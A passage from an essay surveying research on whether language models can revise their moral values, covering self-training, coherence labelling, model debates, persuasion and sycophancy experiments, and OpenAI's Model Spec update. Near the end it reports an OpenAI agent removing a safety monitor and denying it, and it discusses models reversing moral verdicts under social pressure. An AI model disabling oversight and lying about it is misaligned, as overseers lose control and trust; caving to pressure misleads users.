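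A much smaller model, from the Gemma-4 family, argued each dilemma from five ethical standpoints, such as Kant's and the utilitarians'. Each time it wrote eight arguments and compared all 28 possible pairs, judging each pair in both orders. If its preference depended on which argument came first, the pair counted as a tie. Training then made the model more likely to write the kind of argument that had won. Because the same model wrote and judged the arguments, training changed the judge too.

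No person told the model which duty should take priority, and no stronger model judged the arguments. But the team supplied the dilemmas, the standpoints and a list of 15 qualities for the judge to consider, such as relevance, clarity and emotional appeal. Afterwards they tested the model on moral questions from other collections. They compared it with the untrained model, which they tested both with and without four carefully chosen examples in its context.

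| Percentage of cases in which the model | Before training | After training | Untrained, with four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict when the options swap places | 14.3 | 6.6 | 2.1 |
| Sides with the narrator, whoever is narrating | 45.3 | 44.0 | 26.8 |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2 | 7.5 | 29.0 |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5 | 53.4 | not tested |

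Training made the model's verdicts steadier but did not improve them on the other measures. When the two people in a personal quarrel each gave their side separately, the model still sided with whoever was speaking in almost half of cases. After training, it also accepted the user's framing slightly more often and understood fables slightly less well.

The model's prose changed far more. "Must" and "should" became much more common, "thus" replaced "because", and sentences got shorter. This happened under all five standpoints, so the training had not converted the model to any one theory. Answers from Kant's standpoint even used fewer Kantian terms, down from 21.9 to 18.9 per 1,000 words. The team's explanation is that a model rewarded for verdicts learns to reach one, and the easiest premise to build on is whatever the user has just said.

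Four examples improved the model's consistency more than the whole training run did, which suggests that training brought out a way of responding the model already had. The consistency didn't carry over to judging pairs of arguments written by people, where the model's preference depended on the order of the arguments in 38.5 percent of cases after training, up from 29.9 percent before.

The team repeated the training with invented dilemmas instead of the novels, and again with the model's private reasoning exposed to the reward. Both times, verdicts became steadier and siding with the narrator didn't fall. However, they trained only one small model, once in each way. The framing figures also depend heavily on which model scores the answers. When the small model scored its own answers, the rate of accepting the user's framing before training was 5.2 percent, but when a larger model scored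 them, it was 54.3 percent. The two sets of scores agreed only that the rate rose after training.

The fable test has a different limitation. Each fable has one reference moral, so a model that found a better moral would have lost a mark.

### Making the answers fit together

Other researchers have had much better results by rewarding agreement among a model's answers. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced a method called internal coherence maximization. It starts from a list of claims that nobody has labelled, such as that it is polite to quit a job without notice, and searches for the set of "true" and "false" labels with the highest score:

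U = αP − I.

The model assigns a probability to each claim's current label, given the claim and the labels of all the others. P is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. I is the number of contradictions, such as labeling A better than B and also B better than A, and α is the weight given to P.

For example, take ten claims, with α equal to 1 and logarithms to base 2. If the model could guess each label from the other nine with 90 percent confidence, the labels would score 10 × log₂ 0.9, or about −1.5. At 60 percent confidence, they would score about −7.4. Labeling every claim true might raise the confidence to 99 percent, for a score of about −0.1, but two contradictions would lower that to about −2.1, which is worse than the first set's score.

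The search begins with a few random labels, typically eight. It then picks a claim, gives it the label that the model rates most likely given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. Early on, it sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, to avoid getting stuck. Finally, the researchers train the model on the finished labels.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) applied this method to morality in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*. They gave four open models the claims and the rule about contradictions, but no human labels. On about 2,000 everyday judgments, each model's labels agreed with people's at least 81 percent of the time. Three of the four models did slightly better when trained on their own labels than on human ones. On a second collection, the method raised a small Mistral model from 67 to 96 percent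 on common-sense morality, but only from 49 to 60 percent on questions about which of two outcomes was more pleasant.

These results are impressive, but every score measures agreement with judgments people had already made. If someone had built such a test in 1850 from the opinions of Virginia slaveholders, a model would have lost marks for labelling slavery as wrong. A perfect score would have meant that the model had no new values on those questions, and a lower score could not have shown whether its disagreements were discoveries or mistakes. A better test would run the algorithm on a vintage model and score its labels once against the opinions of the model's own period and once against later ones.

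Wen and colleagues also showed that the method can't find a preference the model lacks. They made pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and labeled that one better. Nothing in a model's training connects good poetry with the sun, and the method did no better than chance.

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) explain in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* that when nobody supplies the correct answers, they come from the model's original training, and the search for coherent answers brings them out. They compare this search to reflective equilibrium, and it can likewise overturn a first answer. In their example, 30 percent of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The rest divide evenly among four other combinations: mustard or something else on the burger, with ketchup or something else on the fries. Mayonnaise is not the best guess for burgers alone, because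 35 percent of people use mustard. But mayonnaise on both is the likeliest pair, since every other pair has only 17.5 percent.

A model that looks for coherence can reach a verdict it would not have given if asked the question alone. This is a modest form of internal change, and something like it may have happened in another test by Alizadeh and colleagues, which asked models whether each of 213 groups of people had each of 38 human rights. Before any further training, the models got about 12 percent of the answers wrong, and coherence labelling cut that to about 4 percent. If a model grants a right to nearly everyone, a label that denies it to one group is hard to predict from the other labels. Gregory of Nyssa's argument about slaves was roughly similar. But the rights came from the Universal Declaration of 1948, which has been famous for decades, and the gains were smallest for religion,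 sexual orientation and gender identity.

More searching isn't always better. Qiu and colleagues ran 40 rounds of a related method on a small model doing school arithmetic problems. The model started at 25 percent correct and finished at 36 percent, but it averaged 46 percent in its best round, typically about halfway through. They think the search can settle on answers that agree with each other but are wrong.

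### Copies talking to copies

Copies of a model could also argue with each other, as rabbis did. Qiu and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, if two copies keep rewriting their arguments in reply to each other, the opening argument eventually stops mattering. The chance of ending up with any given pair of arguments then depends only on the model's own probabilities. Real conversations don't meet these conditions exactly, since earlier turns stay in the context, but the influence of the starting point can fade in much the same way.

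The best-known case is in Anthropic's May 2025 system card, or testing report, for its model Claude Opus 4. Researchers connected two copies of the model and told them little except that they had complete freedom. In 90 to 100 percent of the conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and their own existence. By the thirtieth turn, most had moved on to cosmic unity and profuse thanks, often with Sanskrit, emojis or blank space. When the copies could end the conversation, they usually did after about seven turns, before the spiritual stage. Even in safety tests where the model had a task, about 13 percent of conversations reached that stage within 50 turns.

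Anthropic had not intentionally trained the model to do this. The blogger Scott Alexander has suggested that each copy responds slightly more warmly than the other did. If every reply were 10 percent more effusive than the last, 30 replies would multiply the effusiveness by about 17.

That explanation may work for warmth, but newer evidence suggests that opinions don't escalate in the same way. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models discuss 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. Pairs of copies of different models sounded alike at first, but each pair then drifted towards a manner typical of its model. When neither copy was assigned a side to defend, the opinions the copies reported levelled off rather than becoming steadily more extreme. The level depended on the model. Grok 4.1 stayed on the supportive side of the scale, and Claude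 Haiku stayed just below the midpoint.

When different models were paired, they influenced each other unequally. Claude Haiku moved about 27 percent of the way towards where its partner would have ended up alone, and GPT-4.1 nano moved about 67 percent. Each model is outside input for the other. Most of these measurements describe how the models talked, so they are weaker evidence about values than the opinion scores.

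Researchers have also passed text along a chain of copies, each of which saw only what the previous one had written. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran chains of 50 steps and measured properties such as how positive or toxic the text was. They then fitted a line:

final score = I + s × initial score.

If s is 0, every text ends at the same score, wherever it started. Suppose I is 4 and s is 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 10. A text that starts at 0 ends at 4, one that starts at 10 ends at 6 (4 + 0.2 × 10), and one that starts at 5 stays at 5. Perez and colleagues call that unchanging score an attractor. The pull toward the attractor was stronger when the instructions were looser, for example when the researchers asked each copy of the model to continue a text rather than just rephrase it.

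Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, made the chains 100 steps long to see what happens to disagreement. They began with a text that set out three views on how organizations should handle personal data and acknowledged that each had costs. By the end, an average of only 0.91 of the three views remained, and only 59 percent of the texts still mentioned any trade-off. Yet the final texts hardly took sides, as their advocacy score rose only from 1.04 to 1.88 on a scale of 1 to 5.

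They asked each copy to share "the important parts", which encouraged it to leave things out, and they searched for the views by keyword, so they may have missed some that survived in other words. Even so, a tradition that passed on its commentary this way would soon lose minority opinions like Rabbi Eliezer's, which the Babylonian Talmud kept.

### Drift and revision

None of these conversations or chains shows a model reasoning its way to a new value. In reasoned revision, an argument changes the model's view, and the model would have kept its old view if the argument had been missing or bad, whereas a model that drifts ends up with much the same view whatever anyone says. Repeating a conversation with a broken argument in place of a sound one would help to distinguish the two. If the copies still come to oppose the death penalty when the only argument against it lacks a necessary premise,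 the argument probably didn't change their view.

A model's stated reasons are not enough to answer this question. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) sorted more than 600 answers to six classic dilemmas from 13 models by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning, which run from fear of punishment to universal principles. The top two stages accounted for 86 percent of the answers, whereas about half of human adults reason at the fourth stage. The results did not differ significantly whether the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning or for the view of a moral philosopher. Some models also gave reasons from a higher stage for choices that fitted a lower one.

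Kasat and colleagues suspect that the models have learned to sound morally mature without reasoning that way. Their evidence is mixed, because a person with firm principles would also give similar reasons in different dilemmas, and other models sorted the responses. The mismatch between the models' stated reasons and their choices is more worrying, because if a reason didn't produce a choice, correcting the reason may not change the choice.

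### Why mathematics is different

In mathematics, reasoning from fixed premises has produced new conclusions. On November 20, 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, published that month in the newsletter Understanding AI, reports that he found it with the company's model Claude. The proof used old axioms and required no new observations. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that the proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The communities certified the proof as correct the day after its release, following several independent checks.

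Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) describes how Alpöge guided the approach until Claude overtook him near the end, so the loop wasn't strictly closed. But whether the proof is valid doesn't depend on who suggested which step. The data processing inequality doesn't rule out such a proof either, because a theorem need not add information about whoever chose the axioms.

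A proof checker applies rules that people fixed in advance and gives a model no information about the world. In principle, the model could apply the rules itself, but the checker is useful because it applies them reliably. The model can therefore try a million arguments, keep the one that passes, and build on it without carrying a hidden mistake forward.

Loops without such a check tend to stall. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes an experiment, Mirror Loop, in which models criticised and rewrote their own answers for ten rounds. The amount of new information in each rewrite fell by 55 percent as the models increasingly reworded what they had. After a single verification step in the third round, the amount of new information rose again.

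*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) reports a larger contrast. A system trained repeatedly on its own guesses about the hidden process behind some data. The guesses agreed with one another, but the system's accuracy on outside data stayed at about 54 percent. When an independent check confirmed or rejected the guesses, accuracy rose to 99 percent.

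A model can act as its own checker only if it is good at checking. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes tests with puzzles in which some people always lie and the others always tell the truth. A model with 4 billion parameters taught itself to do better on puzzles with two or three people, but struggled to produce useful feedback for puzzles with six to eight. A smaller one often changed right answers to wrong ones. The model in the DeepMind experiment also nominally had 4 billion parameters. A larger one might have learned more from judging its own arguments, but it would still have needed some way to tell a better moral judgment from a more forceful one.

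### Did the model already hold it?

Even with a perfect checker, self-training may only bring out what a model could already do. In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026), a model trained on its own solutions to small text-editing problems, and a program checked each solution exactly. The model improved from round to round, but the untrained model overtook it when given enough attempts at each problem. Training had made good answers more likely without extending what the model could solve. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a technical overview, describes research that uses the term "sharpening" for this effect.

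A closed loop may still produce something new even if the model could already have reached it with enough attempts. "Could reach with enough attempts" is a very weak standard, because a language model gives some tiny probability to almost any text. By that standard, an early model already held a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, along with an astronomical number of failed proofs. Finding the proof that works is most of what people mean by a discovery. Similarly, somebody would still have to recognise a rare moral reading among all the others.

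*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) considers a program that proposes changes to itself and a checker that must accept or reject each one in a finite time. It proves that no general-purpose checker can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. The difficulty comes from self-reference. An update could predict the checker's decision about it, then perform badly if accepted and well if rejected, so either decision would be wrong.

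The guarantee returns if people limit the length of each test and the number of proposals, but it then covers only the score that the test measures. That may be good enough for a chess program, because everyone agrees that the aim is to win. A model revising its values would need a score for values, and whoever chose that score would already have settled much of the question.

### What could check a value

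In the earlier example of a believer with three beliefs about slavery and God's image, a logic solver would quickly confirm that the beliefs can't all be true, but it couldn't determine which one to give up. In the DeepMind experiment, the solver likewise confirmed that two duties conflicted, but nothing checked how the model chose between them. The team suggests weighting the duties so that a solver could work out which ones take priority. But somebody would have to choose the weights, and the believer's verdict on slavery depended on how the beliefs were weighted.

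Where people agree on the premises, a proof checker like Lean could confirm that a new moral requirement follows from them, much as it confirms a theorem. It can't determine which premises to accept, in morality or in mathematics. Mathematicians mostly agree on their axioms, but readers of scripture and constitutions often disagree about their premises.

They also disagree about how to translate the text into logic. Lean could settle whether Alpöge's proof was valid because mathematicians already knew how to state the Riemann hypothesis precisely. A solver could work on Exodus 21:24 only after somebody had specified whether "eye for eye" meant a blinding or a payment, and that choice would already be the reinterpretation.

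People could check the readings a model proposes by accepting or rejecting them. Their verdicts would be outside input. They would also judge by the values they already had, so they might well reject a reading that later generations would accept, as most of Gregory's contemporaries rejected his.

Experience can check some of the factual claims that support a value. Emancipation, for example, showed that the British planters' prediction about freed slaves was wrong. The prediction was consistent with the planters' other beliefs, so a model trained only on their writings could not have found the mistake by searching for contradictions. But the evidence refuted only the prediction, so someone who thought slavery was right for other reasons could have gone on thinking so.

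## Can prompts and use after release supply the missing input?

A model trained only on the writings of British planters could still learn how freed people lived after emancipation if somebody pasted a report from Jamaica into its context. People constantly give released models outside material like this, including contracts, test results, news stories and accounts of their own troubles. Whether it makes up for what a frozen model lacks depends on what material the model receives, how long that material stays available to it and who chooses it.

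### How new material gets in

The simplest way for new input to reach a model after release is through a conversation. A user types a question or attaches a document, and the company that built the app usually adds instructions. The model processes all of this before it answers, but keeps none of it when the conversation ends.

Memory and retrieval last longer than a single conversation. Some assistants save notes about a user and add them to the context of later conversations. Others search the web or an organisation's files and add what they find. Saved notes usually concern one person, and software often decides which notes to keep and which search results to show.

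Developers can also change the model itself, by training it further or by rewriting the principles they train it to follow. Training changes the weights, so the model is no longer frozen, and everyone who uses the new version gets the result. If a developer only puts the new principles into the context, the weights stay the same and only the model's input changes. Users' objections can also reach a model through retraining, but only if the developer selects them.

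| Way in | What enters | How long it lasts | Who selects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Questions, documents, arguments, testimony | Until the conversation ends | The user and the company behind the app |
| Memory and retrieval | Saved notes, search results, stored files | Until someone deletes or replaces them | Users, and the software that saves and searches |
| Retraining or new principles | New text, ratings, rewritten rules | Until the next version | The developer |

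### Ask, debate, ask again

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how far a long context can change a model's opinions. The researchers asked a model a question, gave it something to do, and then asked the same question again, without changing its weights.

In one set of tests, two different models debated each other for ten rounds. They argued about 30 moral dilemmas, which a language model had written from principles in Michael Sandel's book *Justice*, and 30 safety questions, requests that one model would help with and the other would refuse. In a variant, only one model tried to persuade the other, using an assigned technique such as presenting facts or appealing to empathy.

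Another set of tests used 51 political survey questions on subjects such as gun control and abortion. The model either read up to 80,000 words of conservative or progressive writing, or researched similar material on the web and wrote a report. Nobody tried to persuade it of anything.

| Model | Positions changed after debate (%) | After long reading (%) | After its own research (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
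| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | 27.2 | 10.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | 13.0 | 9.5 |

One-sided persuasion moved GPT-5 even further than debate did. When the other model presented facts, GPT-5 changed 72.7 percent of its positions, while Claude Sonnet 4 changed 27.2 percent. Part of that gap comes from the safety questions, where Claude often refused the request and its refusals tended to convince the other model that the request was harmful.

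The debate figures aren't directly comparable with the others, because they used different questions and Geng and colleagues looked for topics on which models disagree. A model may not hold firm positions on such topics to begin with. At the other end of the table, the 1.7 percent for GPT-5's research is less than one of the 51 questions, so the research may have changed nothing beyond what chance would. Geng and colleagues think research had less effect than reading because research software tends to collect short excerpts and summaries, partly for copyright reasons, whereas the reading test put long passages of a book into the context.

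The models' behaviour changed as well as their stated beliefs. Geng and colleagues also gave them tasks in which choosing one tool over another implied a position, as booking a vegan restaurant might. After debate, the positions implied by Claude Sonnet 4's choices changed in 40.0 percent of cases, more often than its stated positions did. For GPT-5 the figure was 40.6 percent, but its stated positions changed more often than that. Under persuasion, stated positions moved in the early rounds and then settled, while behaviour kept shifting.

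Counting changed answers can also miss part of the effect. In *Bad company corrupts good morals* (2026), models given a long run of negative first-person stories changed in tone and social reasoning, but often still answered standard tests correctly.

### Changed answers and better answers

Long reading moved the models toward the politics of whatever they had read. A model that becomes more conservative after a conservative book and more progressive after a progressive one can't have improved both times on the same question. So although Justice Kennedy also changed his position after hearing new arguments, these numbers aren't good evidence that frozen models can improve their positions through reading.

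Geng and colleagues also tested whether the models were learning from particular facts. They took three conservative and three progressive works and ten of the political topics, found the sentences in each work most closely related to each topic, and blanked them out. Grok 4 changed its position 90 percent of the time after reading the conservative works, both when they were intact and when the 200 most relevant sentences were missing. Giving the model only the relevant sentences generally had no more effect than the full text, and sometimes less.

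This suggests that Grok 4 was responding to a general outlook rather than to evidence about gun control. It isn't proof, because the method for finding relevant sentences looks for similar meaning and could miss an argument for limited government that bears on gun control without mentioning guns. DeepSeek-V3.1 also behaved differently, with its rate on the conservative works falling from 16.7 to 6.7 percent when the relevant sentences were missing. With three works and ten topics, though, that drop may amount to only three answers.

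A human reader can also pick up an outlook from a book. The Orthodox migrants Soloveitchik describes came to admire exactness, though no one had proved to them that they should. So a shift of this kind may well count as reinterpretation caused by outside input, but it gives no reason to trust the new reading more than the old one.

Models may change a moral verdict even when nobody offers them an argument. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested nine models. After a model had answered a two-option question, they asked it again, adding only that experts, or most people, favoured a particular answer. On factual questions, the models gave up a wrong answer 40.2 percent of the time when nudged towards the right one, and gave up a right answer 31.8 percent of the time when nudged towards the wrong one. On moral questions the two rates were nearly equal, at 36.8 and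 37.1 percent. Asking the models to reason step by step raised both rates, and telling them to ignore other people's opinions lowered both.

Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can't tell good moral pressure from bad, but their data suggest a simpler explanation. Before any nudge, the models gave the reference answer to the moral questions only 50.3 percent of the time, which is about chance. If a model's answers are unrelated to the reference answers, "helpful" and "misleading" nudges both just push against its first answer, and it will automatically reverse at the same rate under both. The results are still worrying, because the models reversed more than a third of their moral verdicts without being given a reason. The models were also fairly old. One of them, GPT-4o, changed its answers much less often than average, about 13 to 15 percent of the time.

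### What newer models do

More recent models still change their answers, but more selectively. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Qwen-3.7-Max, 78 moral dilemmas to answer on a scale from 1 to 7. They then reminded each model of its answer and presented an argument for a position a chosen number of steps away. When that position was one or two steps away, the models' average answer moved 30 to 50 percent of the way toward it. When it was four or more steps away, the average moved only 7 to 24 percent of the way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most resistant to distant positions. In 157 such trials, it gave no extra probability to the position the argument recommended.

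The percentages make the difference look larger than it is. A model that closes 30 to 50 percent of a two-step gap moves between 0.6 and 1 step, and one that closes 7 to 24 percent of a five-step gap moves between about 0.35 and 1.2 steps. A distant view may therefore move a model about as far as a nearby one, but it leaves the model much further from agreeing. Perhaps several modest arguments in a row would move a model further than one bold argument, which is roughly how traditions tend to move. Wang and Koch tested single steps, so this is a guess.

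The pattern didn't appear on factual questions, where Qwen-3.7-Max didn't shift at any distance. This fits the idea that a model can check factual claims but has little to check moral claims against.

Ordinary conversation seems to be enough to produce large changes. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) followed models through five turns of discussion with simulated users. The model kept the same verdict from the first turn to the fifth in only 31.5 percent of conversations. When the user had a definite opinion, the model moved from a verdict that didn't match it to one that did in 44 percent of conversations. Some of these models had started out neutral or had refused to answer, so they were taking a side for the first time rather than switching sides.

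Extra reasoning has much less effect. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared the verdicts five model families gave immediately with those they gave after extended reasoning. Reasoning reversed 1 percent of verdicts for Claude and Gemini, 6 percent for GPT-5.5, 8 percent for DeepSeek and 9 percent for Qwen. It more often changed the ethical theory stated as the basis for a verdict. Geng and colleagues asked different questions, so the comparison is rough, but a frozen model's moral verdicts seem to depend more on the text it has just been given than on how long it reasons.

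### Where context stops working

Several experiments suggest that there are some outlooks no prompt can give a model, even though context can move it this easily.

Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, tried to get GPT-4o to write like someone from before the First World War by giving it a passage from a book published between 1905 and 1914 and asking it to continue in the same style. A second model, which they had trained to estimate publication dates, dated most of the continuations to the twenty-first century. Supplying 20 sample passages instead of one did not improve the results. On a measure where zero means two sets of dates match perfectly, GPT-4o scored 0.310 with one example and 0.350 with twenty. A tiny model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914 scored 0.006.

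Other questions covered topics on which opinion has since changed, such as the cause of beriberi, which doctors then often blamed on a fungus. Experts had to pick the passage from a real period source out of four answers. They chose the genuine passage 56 percent of the time and GPT-4o's answer 10 percent of the time. Further training on period answers worked better than prompting, and experts mistook the answers of a smaller model trained this way for the genuine passage 30 percent of the time. Some prompted models' answers were recognizably modern because they mentioned that a certain fact was not yet known in 1914.

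GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may be better mimics. Still, the failure suggests that prompts are bad at removing a model's existing assumptions. If Lessig is right that readings change when people stop finding something obvious, then a model has to stop taking its old beliefs for granted as well as add a new one, and a few paragraphs of context may not achieve that.

Post-training can make this harder. In one common form of it, a reward score r tells the model how good each answer is, and training pushes the model toward

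new probability ∝ old probability × exp(βr),

where β sets how hard training pushes. Suppose a question has two reasonable answers that are equally likely at first, and one earns 0.1 more reward, perhaps because slightly more people liked it. With β at 10, the favoured answer ends up with 73 percent of the probability. With β at 50 it gets more than 99 percent. A small majority among the people rating answers can therefore become near unanimity in the model.

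That formula describes a model's answers when nobody specifies a point of view. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether a prompt can still bring out the opposite outlook. They trained copies of three models toward one end of six cultural scales, such as collectivism to individualism, then described the opposite outlook in the prompt and told the models to answer from it. The models did so easily at first, but as training went on they increasingly gave the trained answer regardless of the instructions, even on topics like work and family that the training had left out.

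When Dierking and colleagues asked the models which of two answers fitted the opposing view, the models usually could no longer tell reliably. Their failure to adopt that view was therefore mostly a loss of ability rather than a refusal. A later reader of the Talmud, by contrast, can at least see what Rabbi Eliezer thought.

This set-up was artificial, because companies train their models on many goals at once, not a single value. The damage was also surprisingly easy to repair. A short course of extra training on matching answers to outlooks raised one model's success at both recognising and following the other view from near zero to over 90 percent, while its default opinions mostly stayed the same. But extra training has to come from a developer, and a user can't provide it by making a good argument.

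Talkie is also well suited to testing whether context can teach a model something its training text never contained, because it can have learned almost nothing about computer programming from text written before 1931. Levine and colleagues put a few short Python programs in its context and then gave it a standard set of programming problems, with 100 attempts at each. It solved a few, and every correct answer was either a single line, such as one that adds two numbers, or a small change to one of the examples. In the most impressive case, the model was given a program that encodes a message by moving each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and it produced the decoding program by changing a plus sign to a minus.

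That one character does suggest some grasp of undoing an operation, and Levine and colleagues saw slow, steady improvement in larger models. A moral idea may also be easier to pick up than a programming language. "Women should be admitted too" needs no new vocabulary, and a reader from 1930 would have understood it, whether or not they agreed. So the Python test is probably better evidence of how much new skill a prompt can convey than of whether it can convey new values.

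### Prompts as petitions

The best argument that prompts can supply the missing input is that judges depend on something very similar. A court must wait for someone to bring a case, and the parties supply most of the facts. Anyone can write a prompt containing the kind of testimony that the father in the donkey case and James Obergefell gave in court.

Prompts may be all that a frozen model needs to apply an old value to a new fact. A model trained on the ban on selling iron to gentiles, but not on Rav Ashi's ruling, could reach that ruling once a user told it that the Persians protected the Jews. The same is true of Bleich and the education of deaf people, and of a list of the states that had stopped executing juveniles. In each case, the reason for the new ruling is a fact that fits in a paragraph. Users also bring models far more cases than any court could hear, and they don't need a lawyer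 to do so.

A court retains what it learns from a petition after the hearing ends. *Obergefell* changed the law for couples who had no part in the case, and the justices remembered James Obergefell's story when they heard the next one. A prompt affects only the conversation it appears in. If one user in a thousand points out that a reading is cruel, the model may well agree, but it will still give the old reading to the other 999.

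An organisation could get around some of this with a shared memory. A religious court, for example, could keep all its rulings and the objections people had raised in a file that the software placed in the model's context every time. The file would grow like a body of commentary while the weights stayed fixed, which is probably the closest a frozen model can come to living in a tradition. Someone would still have to decide what went into the file. Wang and Koch found that models are more easily swayed by a view when it is presented as their own earlier judgment, even though the researchers had made those judgments up. Stored rulings might therefore carry weight as precedent whether they were real or forged.

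Who is asking matters as well. A court normally hears from both sides, and the losing side's lawyer has every reason to expose a weak argument. A prompt usually comes from one person who wants a particular answer. Wang and Koch also had models discuss a dilemma with three other copies of themselves, and found that the more capable ones could hold out against a majority but gave in when all three disagreed with them. A lone user with no opponent is unanimous by default. (The openness that lets a user correct a model also makes it easy to manipulate.)

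Finally, the model evaluates any new input using values that were fixed in training. A prompt can supply the premise that the believer in the slavery example had overlooked, but training has already determined how firmly the model holds the beliefs that conflict with it and how readily the model yields to an insistent user. A judge also enters each hearing with values already formed, as Kennedy did in 2005, but earlier hearings may have changed those values, whereas a frozen model's values don't change with use.

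### OpenAI rewrites its rules

Unlike rabbis and judges, developers can change the text. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, combines rules that users can't override with defaults that they can, so it also determines how much a prompt may change a model's behavior.

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new version organises the guidance around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care, and drops most of the detailed style rules. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that its models are taking more consequential actions and need to understand people's intentions and values to act well in situations their instructions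 don't cover.

Like Hillel's reform of debt law, this is a response to new conditions. But OpenAI didn't have to find the five values in the old wording. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy, with the firmest prohibitions unchanged. He also noticed that the instructions to love humanity and to be curious no longer had their own sections. OpenAI had described the cuts as style guidance, and he objects that loving humanity isn't a style. If he is right, the company has played down a value by deleting text, which the rabbis who narrowed the law of the rebellious son could not do.

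By the definitions used here, then, the revision isn't a reinterpretation, and the Spec isn't a canonical text for OpenAI. It is closer to one for the models, which have to work with the Spec as it stands. The new version leaves them some room to interpret. Under it, a model is supposed to follow the spirit of its instructions as well as the letter, and to consider what people would want if they thought about it more. This applies to OpenAI's own instructions too, including the Spec. But the model is not supposed to treat a prediction of what someone might eventually decide as a decision they have already made. A model that found an unnoticed implication in the Spec could point it out, and OpenAI would decide whether to accept it.

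The new guidance on context is similarly cautious. It covers how conversations and saved memories should inform a model's understanding of what people want. Memory used this way mostly helps a model tailor its answers to one person and doesn't build up anything like case law.

New wording doesn't change a model until the model is trained to follow it. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and adds that a week earlier the company had reported that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. OpenAI is also asking the public where they disagree with the balance it struck. Someone who answers is asking OpenAI to change the rules, rather than asking a model to interpret them differently. The request is less likely to succeed than an argument in a chat, but if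 OpenAI accepts it and trains on the new text, it can affect the answers everyone gets.
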